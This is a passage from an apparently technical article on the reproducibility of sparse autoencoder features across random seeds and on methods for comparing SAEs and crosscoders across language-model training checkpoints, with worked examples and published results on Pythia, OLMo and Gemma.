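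Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and on text with that phrase, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. A latent may therefore be missing from a small SAE because the SAE has too few latents to include it.

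A larger dictionary also combines features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The latents for "blue" and "square" would then disappear, although the model has not changed.

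To look for such combinations, Leask and his co-authors trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "science and scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". Given a set of parts, GPT-4o-mini identified which of five latents they belonged to 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of a similar size, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

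A study of checkpoints should therefore use the same width throughout. On this evidence, there is no correct width, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing one to suit the task.

### Why one loss function has many solutions

The loss of an SAE is not convex, so it has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. The seed determines where training starts and therefore which minimum it reaches. Paulo and Belrose point out that this makes some disagreement between seeds unsurprising but does not explain why it is so large. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption tends to increase with longer training while disagreement between seeds decreases.

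A more specific explanation is that several sets of directions can describe the same hidden states equally well. Consider three decoder directions that each follow a single neuron: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run might learn these three instead:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

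Each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The hidden state (1, 1, 1) is the sum of the first three directions and also the sum of the second three. Both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly with three latents at activation 1, so their losses are equal under an L1 penalty and under TopK. But no direction in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so no latents match between the two runs at a threshold of 0.7.

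A hidden state of (1, 0, 0) would favor the first dictionary, because the second could produce it only with a negative activation, which ReLU rules out. The ambiguity is therefore worst for features that rarely occur on their own.

Gerasimov's team found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of about 60% to 65% of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap quite a lot, so the overlap alone is modest evidence. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did about equally well on another, which is stronger evidence.

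They also built a toy case with 100 known, artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered something close to the same plane. They present this as a possible mechanism, which need not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

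*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a similar case at the opposite end of the frequency range. Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and look uninterpretable. Training with a different seed gives different high-frequency latents that occupy the same subspace.

The size of the dictionary relative to the number of features matters as well. Song and his co-authors created artificial data from known features and tried two mismatches:

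- With 160 latents for 80 features, each SAE recovered the features almost perfectly (an average similarity of 0.95), yet two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. The spare latents gave every run a choice of good solutions.
- With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60, because there was not enough room for everything.

When features varied in frequency, the common ones got more than their share of the latents. A real SAE can therefore have too many latents for some topics and too few for others, which fits the low agreement on rare latents in Pythia.

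Song's team adapted a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding to show when two TopK SAEs must have the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of the latents. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data perfectly, every hidden state must be a sum of exactly $k$ directions, no two different sets of activations can give the same sum, and the data must cover enough combinations. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, and nobody can check whether real text covers the required combinations, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why dictionaries differ than for guaranteeing that they match.

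Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different latents on the same input. For example, both could have a direction for capital cities, but only one might activate it on "Canberra". Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved this with a dictionary in which two different pairs of directions span the same plane, so one encoder can use the first pair and another the second with identical reconstructions. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 between runs, but for a typical token, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run corresponded to latents active in the other.

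### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is a different sparsity rule. In the GPT-2 experiments, it bought stability mostly at the expense of reconstruction:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK trained for several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
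| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE leaves about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE with 64 active latents. JumpReLU seems to offer the best tradeoff here. It explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents and has a third as many unstable latents, but it uses 13 more active latents per token. The results for ReLU on Pythia are contradictory, so a researcher should check that any such ranking holds for their own model.

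Pooling leaves the autoencoder's design unchanged and combines latents from several training runs. Gerasimov and co-authors merged the dictionaries of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 latents that had reappeared most often. They then tuned the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On four benchmarks, it did slightly better at classification and automatic interpretation and slightly worse on two tests that switch latents off. Some latents became less stable during tuning, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

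For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute estimate, training ten SAEs that share one run of the language model would take about $7.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly five times as many as training one. That is around 200 H100-hours per checkpoint, or 1,600 for eight checkpoints.

Nelson and his co-authors changed the SAE itself. Their first change lets activations be negative, so that one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. The second adds a penalty when latents that are active together are far from perpendicular. The third replaces the encoder's single step with five. On artificial data, all three together gave almost perfect agreement, with an average similarity of 0.999 in the easier of two settings. Pythia-160M was less cooperative:

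| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The first change alone produced the most agreement. The full version reconstructed best but agreed less than plain TopK, and took about five hours to train instead of four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. The near-perfect result on artificial data did not carry over, and the same may be true of other methods tested mainly on artificial data.

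Choi and colleagues dropped the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for every token to find the best activations for the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary. They tested it on two language models and two vision models with three seeds each. Compared with the strongest of six SAE designs on each measure, it improved agreement between dictionaries by 1.9% and between activations by 13.3%. The paper's headline gains of 17.6% and 35.9% are relative to the average of the six.

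On Pythia-160M, ConSDL took eight to ten times as long to train as TopK and about twenty times as long to apply to new text, not counting the language model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, multiplying the SAE's part of the computation by ten would raise the total about fivefold, much like pooling ten SAEs. ConSDL did no better than the best SAEs at classifying text with one or five latents. The language models in these tests had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the authors say they don't know whether the gains would last at larger scales. ConSDL uses a lot of computation for a modest gain in dictionary agreement, but it is easier to justify if a study depends on which latents are active on particular tokens.

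### Does a dictionary have to be unique?

Song and his co-authors argue that researchers should report the agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. They note that two designs with the same reconstruction error can differ a great deal in agreement, and that when a laboratory publishes an SAE for others to use, every later result depends on the chance outcomes of one training run. In their experience, two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate. Nelson and his co-authors go further and call reproducibility a "bare minimum" for work that claims to uncover a model's true mechanism, because two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be right.

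Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states, one of several possible ones, and don't expect it to list the features the model really uses. The example with three directions partly supports this view, since both dictionaries describe the hidden state correctly and we have no more reason to call one true than the other. Song and colleagues concede that inconsistent SAEs can still be useful for exploration, and that longer training may be a better use of a one-off study's budget.

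How much the disagreement matters depends on the claim. If a latent picks out capital cities in new text, and switching it off makes the model worse at naming them, both findings hold even if a second run would not have produced the same latent. But a single run can't support a claim that a latent is missing, that it appeared at a certain point in training, or that half the dictionary changed, because another seed might have given a different result. Studies of checkpoints are likely to make these claims.

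Using the same seed for every checkpoint does not solve this problem, because the latents would then agree partly as a result of their shared starting weights. That could make a changing model look more constant than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed, and they think this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

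Training a second SAE with a new seed gives a fairer baseline. By the earlier estimate, this would increase the compute for each checkpoint by about half, because the language model has to run only once for both SAEs. Measuring the baseline only at the final checkpoint would be risky. SAEs on the random GPT-2 agreed far less than those on the trained one, so agreement between seeds may rise during pretraining. A baseline from the final checkpoint would then be too high for early ones.

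## Can autoencoders trained on different checkpoints be compared?

Researchers can compare SAEs trained on different checkpoints, but the comparison means little unless they know how much two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would differ. They have tried training a separate SAE for each checkpoint, initializing each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE, and applying one SAE to several versions of a model.

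### Separate autoencoders and the seed baseline

In *Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis (2024) trained SAEs on various checkpoints of Pythia-70M, the smallest model discussed so far, and looked for corresponding latents between checkpoints. Inglis reports that the matching succeeded and that simpler features appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

A match between latents from two checkpoints is more informative than a failure to find one. If the SAEs started from different random weights, two unrelated latents will almost never point in nearly the same direction, so a close match is good evidence that the model had the feature at both checkpoints. A missing match could just as well be due to the SAE as to a change in the model. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with two different seeds, the SAEs shared only 30% of their latents, though the share tended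 to be higher for smaller models. A latent found only in the later SAE may therefore represent a feature that the earlier SAE missed. Inglis's summary of the project mentions no second seed, so some of the features that seemed to emerge late could have been present earlier.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) states that separately trained SAEs would "preclude direct feature comparisons" between stages of training. That seems too strong, because researchers can train two SAEs on the same checkpoint with different seeds and use the rate at which their features match as a baseline for comparisons across checkpoints.

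Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on an early checkpoint and one on a late checkpoint, with different seeds, and 60% of the early latents have a match in the late dictionary. This looks as if the model has replaced 40% of its features. The researcher then trains another SAE on the late checkpoint with a new seed, and 70% of the latents match between the two late SAEs. For every 100 latents:

| Comparison | Matched | Unmatched |
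|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoint, two seeds | 70 | 30 |
| Early and late checkpoint | 60 | 40 |

A new seed alone leaves 30 latents unmatched, so the change of checkpoint accounts for only about 10 of the 40. Let $r$ be the share of features that survived from the early checkpoint to the late one. If the late SAE finds a surviving feature 70% of the time, then

$$0.7\,r = 0.6, \qquad r \approx 0.86$$

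On this estimate, about 14% of the model's features changed, not 40%. The formula assumes that features with unreliable latents are no more likely to change than the others. This is doubtful because latents for rare subjects are the least reproducible, and a model is probably still learning facts about rare subjects late in training.

The researcher also needs to train an autoencoder from a second seed at the early checkpoint. If autoencoders trained from two seeds share only 55% of their latents there, a 60% match between checkpoints lies between the two seed baselines and is no longer evidence of change.

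Even a clear gap does not show that features appeared or disappeared. For example, the model may still represent capital cities but along a different direction, which a rule based on cosine similarity would count as a loss. Matching latents by the tokens that activate them would avoid this, provided the researcher measures the seed baseline by the same rule.

The percentages also don't show which latents changed. For a single concept, training SAEs with several seeds at each checkpoint is more useful than computing an overall match rate. If all ten SAEs trained on the late checkpoint have a latent for capital cities and none of the ten trained on the early checkpoint do, the model or its hidden states very probably changed. If seven of the late SAEs and five of the early ones have it, the difference is almost no evidence of a change.

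In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints without matching latents between them. They trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mostly on English and Japanese. Each SAE took about an hour to train on two A100 GPUs. The researchers sorted every latent by the language of the texts that activated it most. They labelled a latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text was in that language, and mixed otherwise. For 100 latents per checkpoint, they judged by hand whether the latent responded to one token, to a concept, or to nothing recognisable.

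At first, most latents responded to both languages because they were active on seemingly random fragments. By the middle of training, more responded to a single language. One at step 10,000, for example, responded to the English word "known". The share responding to both languages later rose again, but many of these latents now responded to the same idea in each language, such as the definition of a term. Inaba and his co-authors infer that the model learned each language separately before connecting them.

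Such shares can be stable even if few individual latents reappear, so disagreement between seeds is less of a problem here. But the study trained only one SAE per checkpoint, and measuring how much the shares vary by chance would require a second seed. The hand-sorted shares also come from small samples, and with 100 latents, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Nor can we tell from a growing share of concept latents when the model learned about capitals.

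### When two autoencoders share their starting weights

A seed control can mislead if the two comparisons treat starting weights differently. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared original models with pruned versions, in which some weights are set to zero to reduce the compute needed to run the model. The problem is the same as when comparing checkpoints. They trained SAEs with three to five seeds on each version of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted two latents as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7.

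Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched between autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds, compared with 50% to 80% between an original model and a lightly pruned copy. Borobia and his co-authors take this gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning.

The SAEs for the original and pruned models probably started from the same random weights, since the paper uses seed 0 as its reference for comparisons between models. That would better explain the implausible result that the pruned model resembles the original more than the original resembles itself. Training may not have moved the latents very far from those weights, because it used only 1.5 million distinct tokens, which the SAEs must have seen about 27 times or more.

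Shared starting weights could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rare latents survive pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% of weights removed by size, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Song and his co-authors found the reverse between seeds, where rare latents were the least reproducible. Rare latents get few updates in training, so they would tend to stay near their starting directions, which are the same in both SAEs. The match rate does depend on the model, since it fell to 1.2% when the researchers removed 60% of the weights, but its level is weak evidence of how many features survived. Comparing seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on the pruned one would be a fairer test, and the SAEs for it already exist.

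*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the effect of starting weights more directly. For SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on about 200 million hidden states, it reports that 19.8% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a similarity above 0.9 between runs with different seeds, compared with 30.0% between two runs that had the same starting weights but saw the data in a different order. The first figure had been rising during training and the second had been falling, so longer training reduces the influence of the starting weights, but 200 million hidden states were not enough to remove it. Because match rates depend on the length of training, the SAEs in a checkpoint comparison and those in its seed baseline need to be trained on the same number of tokens.

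### Starting each autoencoder from the last one

SAE-Track, a method from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, shares weights between checkpoints on purpose. The main experiment used layer 4 of Pythia-410M and worked as follows:

1. Train an SAE from random weights on the untrained model, using 300 million tokens.
2. Copy its weights and continue training on the next checkpoint's hidden states, using 5 million tokens for each of the first four checkpoints and 15 million for each later one.
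3. Repeat to the end of pretraining, and treat latents with the same position in the dictionary as the same latent throughout.

This is called a warm start. The published schedule has 57 checkpoints, including all of the first 33 and every fifth one after that. Training the SAEs takes about 1.1 billion tokens in total, compared with 17 billion if each checkpoint had a new SAE trained on 300 million tokens. Xu and his co-authors ran the same procedure on two other sizes of Pythia and on two GPT-2 models.

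They justify warm starts with a bound on how far one step of training can move a hidden state:

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the largest possible gradient, and $L$ limits how much a change in the weights can change the hidden state. If the hidden states barely move, the old dictionary should almost fit the new ones. But Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 onwards, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times looser and permits large changes. Xu and colleagues accept that real checkpoints fall short of this ideal.

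To measure how a feature forms, they take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that most strongly activate a latent at the final checkpoint. They then run the same texts through every earlier checkpoint and calculate

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_{\mathrm{random}})$$

where $A_i^t$ is the set of hidden states for latent $i$'s 25 tokens at checkpoint $t$, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. Imagine a latent for capitals whose tokens include "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa". If their hidden states have an average similarity of 0.35 at an early checkpoint, when random tokens have 0.30, the measure is 0.05. If the figures are later 0.70 and 0.25, it is 0.45, and the model has drawn the capitals together.

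For most latents, the measure rose gradually. Latents that respond to a single token, such as "century", already scored highly in the untrained model, which fits the finding by Heap and his co-authors that SAEs on random networks learn mostly such latents. Latents for broader concepts started low, rose and then levelled off. The researchers also read the top texts for 256 latents at different checkpoints. Some latents kept their meaning, some started as noise and became coherent, and others changed meaning. One latent at first responded to "firm" meaning both "solid" and "company", but by the end its strongest examples were all companies.

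This last group shows why a latent's position in the dictionary doesn't reliably show what it represents. A latent for the token "Paris" could become one for capitals in general while keeping the same position. Someone who checked its label only at the end would conclude that the model had represented capitals from the beginning.

Warm starts can make a changing model look constant, because each SAE inherits its latents from the one before. This is the opposite of the risk with separately trained SAEs. A latent may survive from an early checkpoint even though a new SAE would no longer learn it, and a new feature may not be learned until a latent is free to represent it. If shared starting weights still mattered after 200 million hidden states in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, they probably matter much more after the 5 to 15 million tokens that SAE-Track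 uses per checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the final checkpoint and found that its loss, explained variance and number of active latents were similar to those of the last SAE in the chain. The last SAE therefore works about as well as a new one, but the two may not have the same latents. They also ran the chain backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found a similar pattern in the measure of feature formation.

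The backward run addresses the worry that latents from early checkpoints use up the dictionary and leave no room for later features. It doesn't settle whether the continuity comes from each SAE inheriting the previous one's latents, because that happens in a backward chain too. Xu et al. did not repeat the chain with a different seed. They could have trained new SAEs from scratch at a few checkpoints and tested whether the chain's latents matched theirs as often as two new SAEs matched each other.

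The version of $M_i(t)$ based on hidden states is less exposed to this risk than the rest of the study, because it uses the final SAE only to choose the 25 tokens and takes everything else from the language model. However, the final SAE picks tokens that the finished model represents alike, so their similarity will tend to be highest near the end of training. The calculation also leaves out features that the model had early and then lost. Repeating the calculation with tokens chosen by an early SAE would help to correct for this.

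Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction with its own final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off, and many directions kept moving after the latent's meaning had settled. The similarity has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, so a rise by itself proves little. Some of the movement could also come from the SAE, which was trained further at every checkpoint. Training it on another 15 million tokens from an unchanged checkpoint would show how much. If the drift is real, matching features across separately trained SAEs by cosine similarity would miss those that keep their meaning while their direction changes.

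Tracking latents this way can also become unreliable. This happened early in training in one of the GPT-2 models, around the point when the hidden states of unrelated tokens became almost identical and the measure dropped close to zero for every latent.

### Applying one autoencoder to a changed model

Keeping the SAE fixed across checkpoints removes the problem of matching features, because there is only one dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes this approach with Gemma 3 1B. It fine-tunes the model on four tasks and reads the results with the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the original model. The paper argues that any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model, since the SAE did not adapt.

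If a fixed SAE's latent activates differently on the same text at a later checkpoint, the hidden states have changed, but the latent's label may no longer describe what changed. Suppose a latent for capitals activates only above a threshold of 3, and the hidden state for "Paris" scores 4. If fine-tuning rotates the model's direction for capitals by 45 degrees, the score falls to $4 \times \cos 45° \approx 2.8$. The latent no longer activates, although the model represents capitals as strongly as before. A fixed SAE also has no latents for features that the model learns later.

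In both cases the SAE reconstructs the hidden states less well, so reconstruction error is the natural warning sign. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main components of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a pruning method that discards weights that are small or receive weak inputs. They compared how well the original SAEs and new ones trained on the pruned models fit those models. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%.

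Replacing the model's hidden states with the new SAE's reconstructions nevertheless changed its predictions about twice as much as using the original SAE's (a divergence of 0.219 against 0.114). On tests of whether an edit can change one attribute without changing others, the new SAE scored higher for a city's country (0.64 against 0.58) and lower for a Nobel laureate's country of birth (0.63 against 0.79). The study did not match latents or train SAEs with different seeds, so differences this small may partly reflect the particular training run.

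Borobia and colleagues also applied existing SAEs to pruned models, and their results for Gemma 3 1B show how little reconstruction error can reveal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

| Weights removed | Perplexity | Variance unexplained | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| 20%, by size | 94 | 1.5% | 10.2 |
| 30%, by size | 333 | 2.4% | 10.0 |
| 30%, Wanda | 822 | 1.6% | 10.4 |
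| 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| 50%, by size | over 1 million | 7.7% | 4.5 |

The paper concludes that the SAEs remain usable after Wanda removes half the weights. At that point the SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance, even though the model can barely predict text. A few very large components may dominate the variance, in which case an SAE can reconstruct them well and miss almost everything else. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the labels still describe the latents correctly. It would be safer to measure the error on passages about capitals and check that the latent still separates capitals from other cities.

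Error can also be a misleading way to choose between SAEs. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower error than SAEs for the base model, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

An old SAE's error at another checkpoint should also be compared with the error of a new SAE trained there, as Gupte et al. did, because some versions of a model are easier to reconstruct than others. When Borobia et al. trained new SAEs on versions of Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance was 36.7% for the original model and 24.1% for one with 60% of its weights pruned by Wanda.

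Pretraining changes a model far more than light pruning does. He et al. tried one SAE across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, fitting it to the readout's weights instead of hidden states. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. Separate SAEs fitted every checkpoint but used 11% to 14% of their latents per token, compared with 2% to 3.5% for a crosscoder trained on all the checkpoints.

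A researcher could start with an SAE trained on hidden states from the last OLMo checkpoint and work backwards, training a new SAE at every second or third checkpoint to see where the original stops fitting. If the original still fits at 1 trillion tokens but not at 400 billion, its latents can help to date only what the model learned after 1 trillion tokens, and only if the SAE can describe it.

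## Can one shared dictionary cover several checkpoints?

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for all checkpoints, so researchers don't have to match latents between them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the method, and other researchers have since applied it to pretraining. If latent 512 responds to capital cities, it has the same number and meaning at every checkpoint, and the researcher only has to read off how strongly each checkpoint uses it. But a second crosscoder with different starting weights may have no such latent, and a commonly used sparsity penalty can make a feature look new when the model already had it.

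### One activation and several decoder directions

To train a crosscoder, the researcher runs every checkpoint on the same texts. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the hidden state of one token at checkpoint $t$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and its own decoder, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single activation for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

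The activations $z$ are the same for all checkpoints, but latent $i$ has a separate decoder direction $d_i^{(t)}$ for each one. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i^{(t)} \rVert$$

Researchers let the lengths of the decoder directions vary, rather than fixing them as in an ordinary SAE, because the lengths show which checkpoints use each latent. If a latent does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its decoder direction for that checkpoint almost to zero.

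In this made-up example, hidden states have two numbers, and a latent for capital cities has an activation of 4 on "Paris":

| Checkpoint | Decoder direction | Length | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| Middle | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | (3.2, 2.4) |
| Late | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (2.4, 3.2) |

The usual reading is that the feature appeared between the early and middle checkpoints and was still present at the late one, while its direction turned by about 16 degrees. Lengths of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would suggest that the model lost the feature after the middle checkpoint.

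For each latent, only the relative lengths of its decoder directions across checkpoints are meaningful. He and colleagues point out that doubling a latent's activations and halving the lengths of all its decoder directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore often divide each latent's decoder lengths by the largest one.

Even relative lengths are ambiguous, because the activation on a given token is shared. Suppose the late model recognises every capital and the early model only the most frequently mentioned ones. The late hidden state for "Ouagadougou" can activate the latent, and the crosscoder then adds the early direction to the early reconstruction too, where it does harm. Let the activation always be 1, and let the early model represent the feature with strength 1 on a share $p$ of these tokens and not at all on the rest. Without the penalty, the best early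 length $c$ minimises

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which gives $c = p$. A length of 0.5 could therefore mean that the early model represents all capitals half as strongly, or that it fully represents half of them. These are quite different accounts of how a model learns facts, and a relational probe scored country by country could tell them apart.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 800 million tokens of text and 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed hidden states about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number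 of active latents.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint in the LRE study may already be past the point where emergent latents begin to form.

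Directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical latent's direction after that step was nearly perpendicular to its direction before, so matching latents by cosine similarity would fail across that step. Directions then turned much more slowly, but this is weaker evidence because Ge and his co-authors started each latent with the same direction at every checkpoint, which could make the directions look more stable than they are.

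To check their interpretation of the lengths, the researchers trained linear classifiers at each checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether a given latent was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the latent's length, so a latent was generally easier to detect at checkpoints where its direction was longer. They ran this test on a small crosscoder with 6,144 latents.

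Ge's team propose that pretraining has two phases, a statistical one and a feature-learning one. In the first, the model mostly learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. They found that Pythia's predictions quickly became similar to these frequencies, and that its training loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach from them alone. These frequencies aren't enough to complete "The capital of France is", because the prompt ends in the same token for every country. On this account, the model starts to develop the features it needs for that once it has learned the simple statistics.

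Their other evidence for the two phases is a measure of how much of the hidden state each latent has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ rescaled to length one. A latent perpendicular to all others scores 1, and two latents with identical directions score ½ each. The total over all latents fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder. The researchers interpret this as the early latents being compressed to make room for emergent ones. The total depends on the size of the dictionary, so the fall and rise are more informative than the 70%.

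More complex latents tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 emergent latents for complexity, and the ratings correlated with the time of the peak at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for a few well-known types. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

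To connect latents with performance, Ge and his co-authors used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to choose "are" over "is". Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a version of the input $x$ with singular and plural swapped. The estimated contribution of latent $i$ at a checkpoint is

$$\big[z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\big] \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

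They took the gradient at ten points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can mislead when the model's response is curved. Latents for plural nouns appeared first, followed by latents that mark a phrase such as "near the desk" or its end. Switching off a few dozen of the highest-scoring latents destroyed the model's performance at each checkpoint, and keeping only those latents largely restored it. Random latents had far less effect. On a harder task, where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, switching off the top latents also hurt performance, but keeping only those latents was not enough to restore it.

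### Three checkpoints at a time

*Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, compares only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder. The researchers studied Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. To choose checkpoints, they plotted each model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement over training and the similarity of its middle-layer hidden states between every pair of checkpoints. They picked checkpoints where either plot changed sharply and added the final one.

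In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, so its three checkpoints are at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The checkpoints are at 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens for OLMo-1B and at 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the penalty given above.

Instead of reading lengths, Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each latent matters for the task. For the prompt "The octopi", the correct continuation is "have" and the wrong one is "has". Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect of latent $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero:

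$$E_i^{(t)} = m^{(t)}(z_i = 0) - m^{(t)}$$

A positive value means that the latent helps the model choose the right verb. Switching off 16,384 latents one by one would be slow, so they estimated all the effects together from gradients at ten points. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$R_i^{(t)} = \frac{|E_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_s |E_i^{(s)}|}$$

If a latent has effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at three checkpoints, its shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Here are some of the latents from the Pythia triplet:

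| The latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
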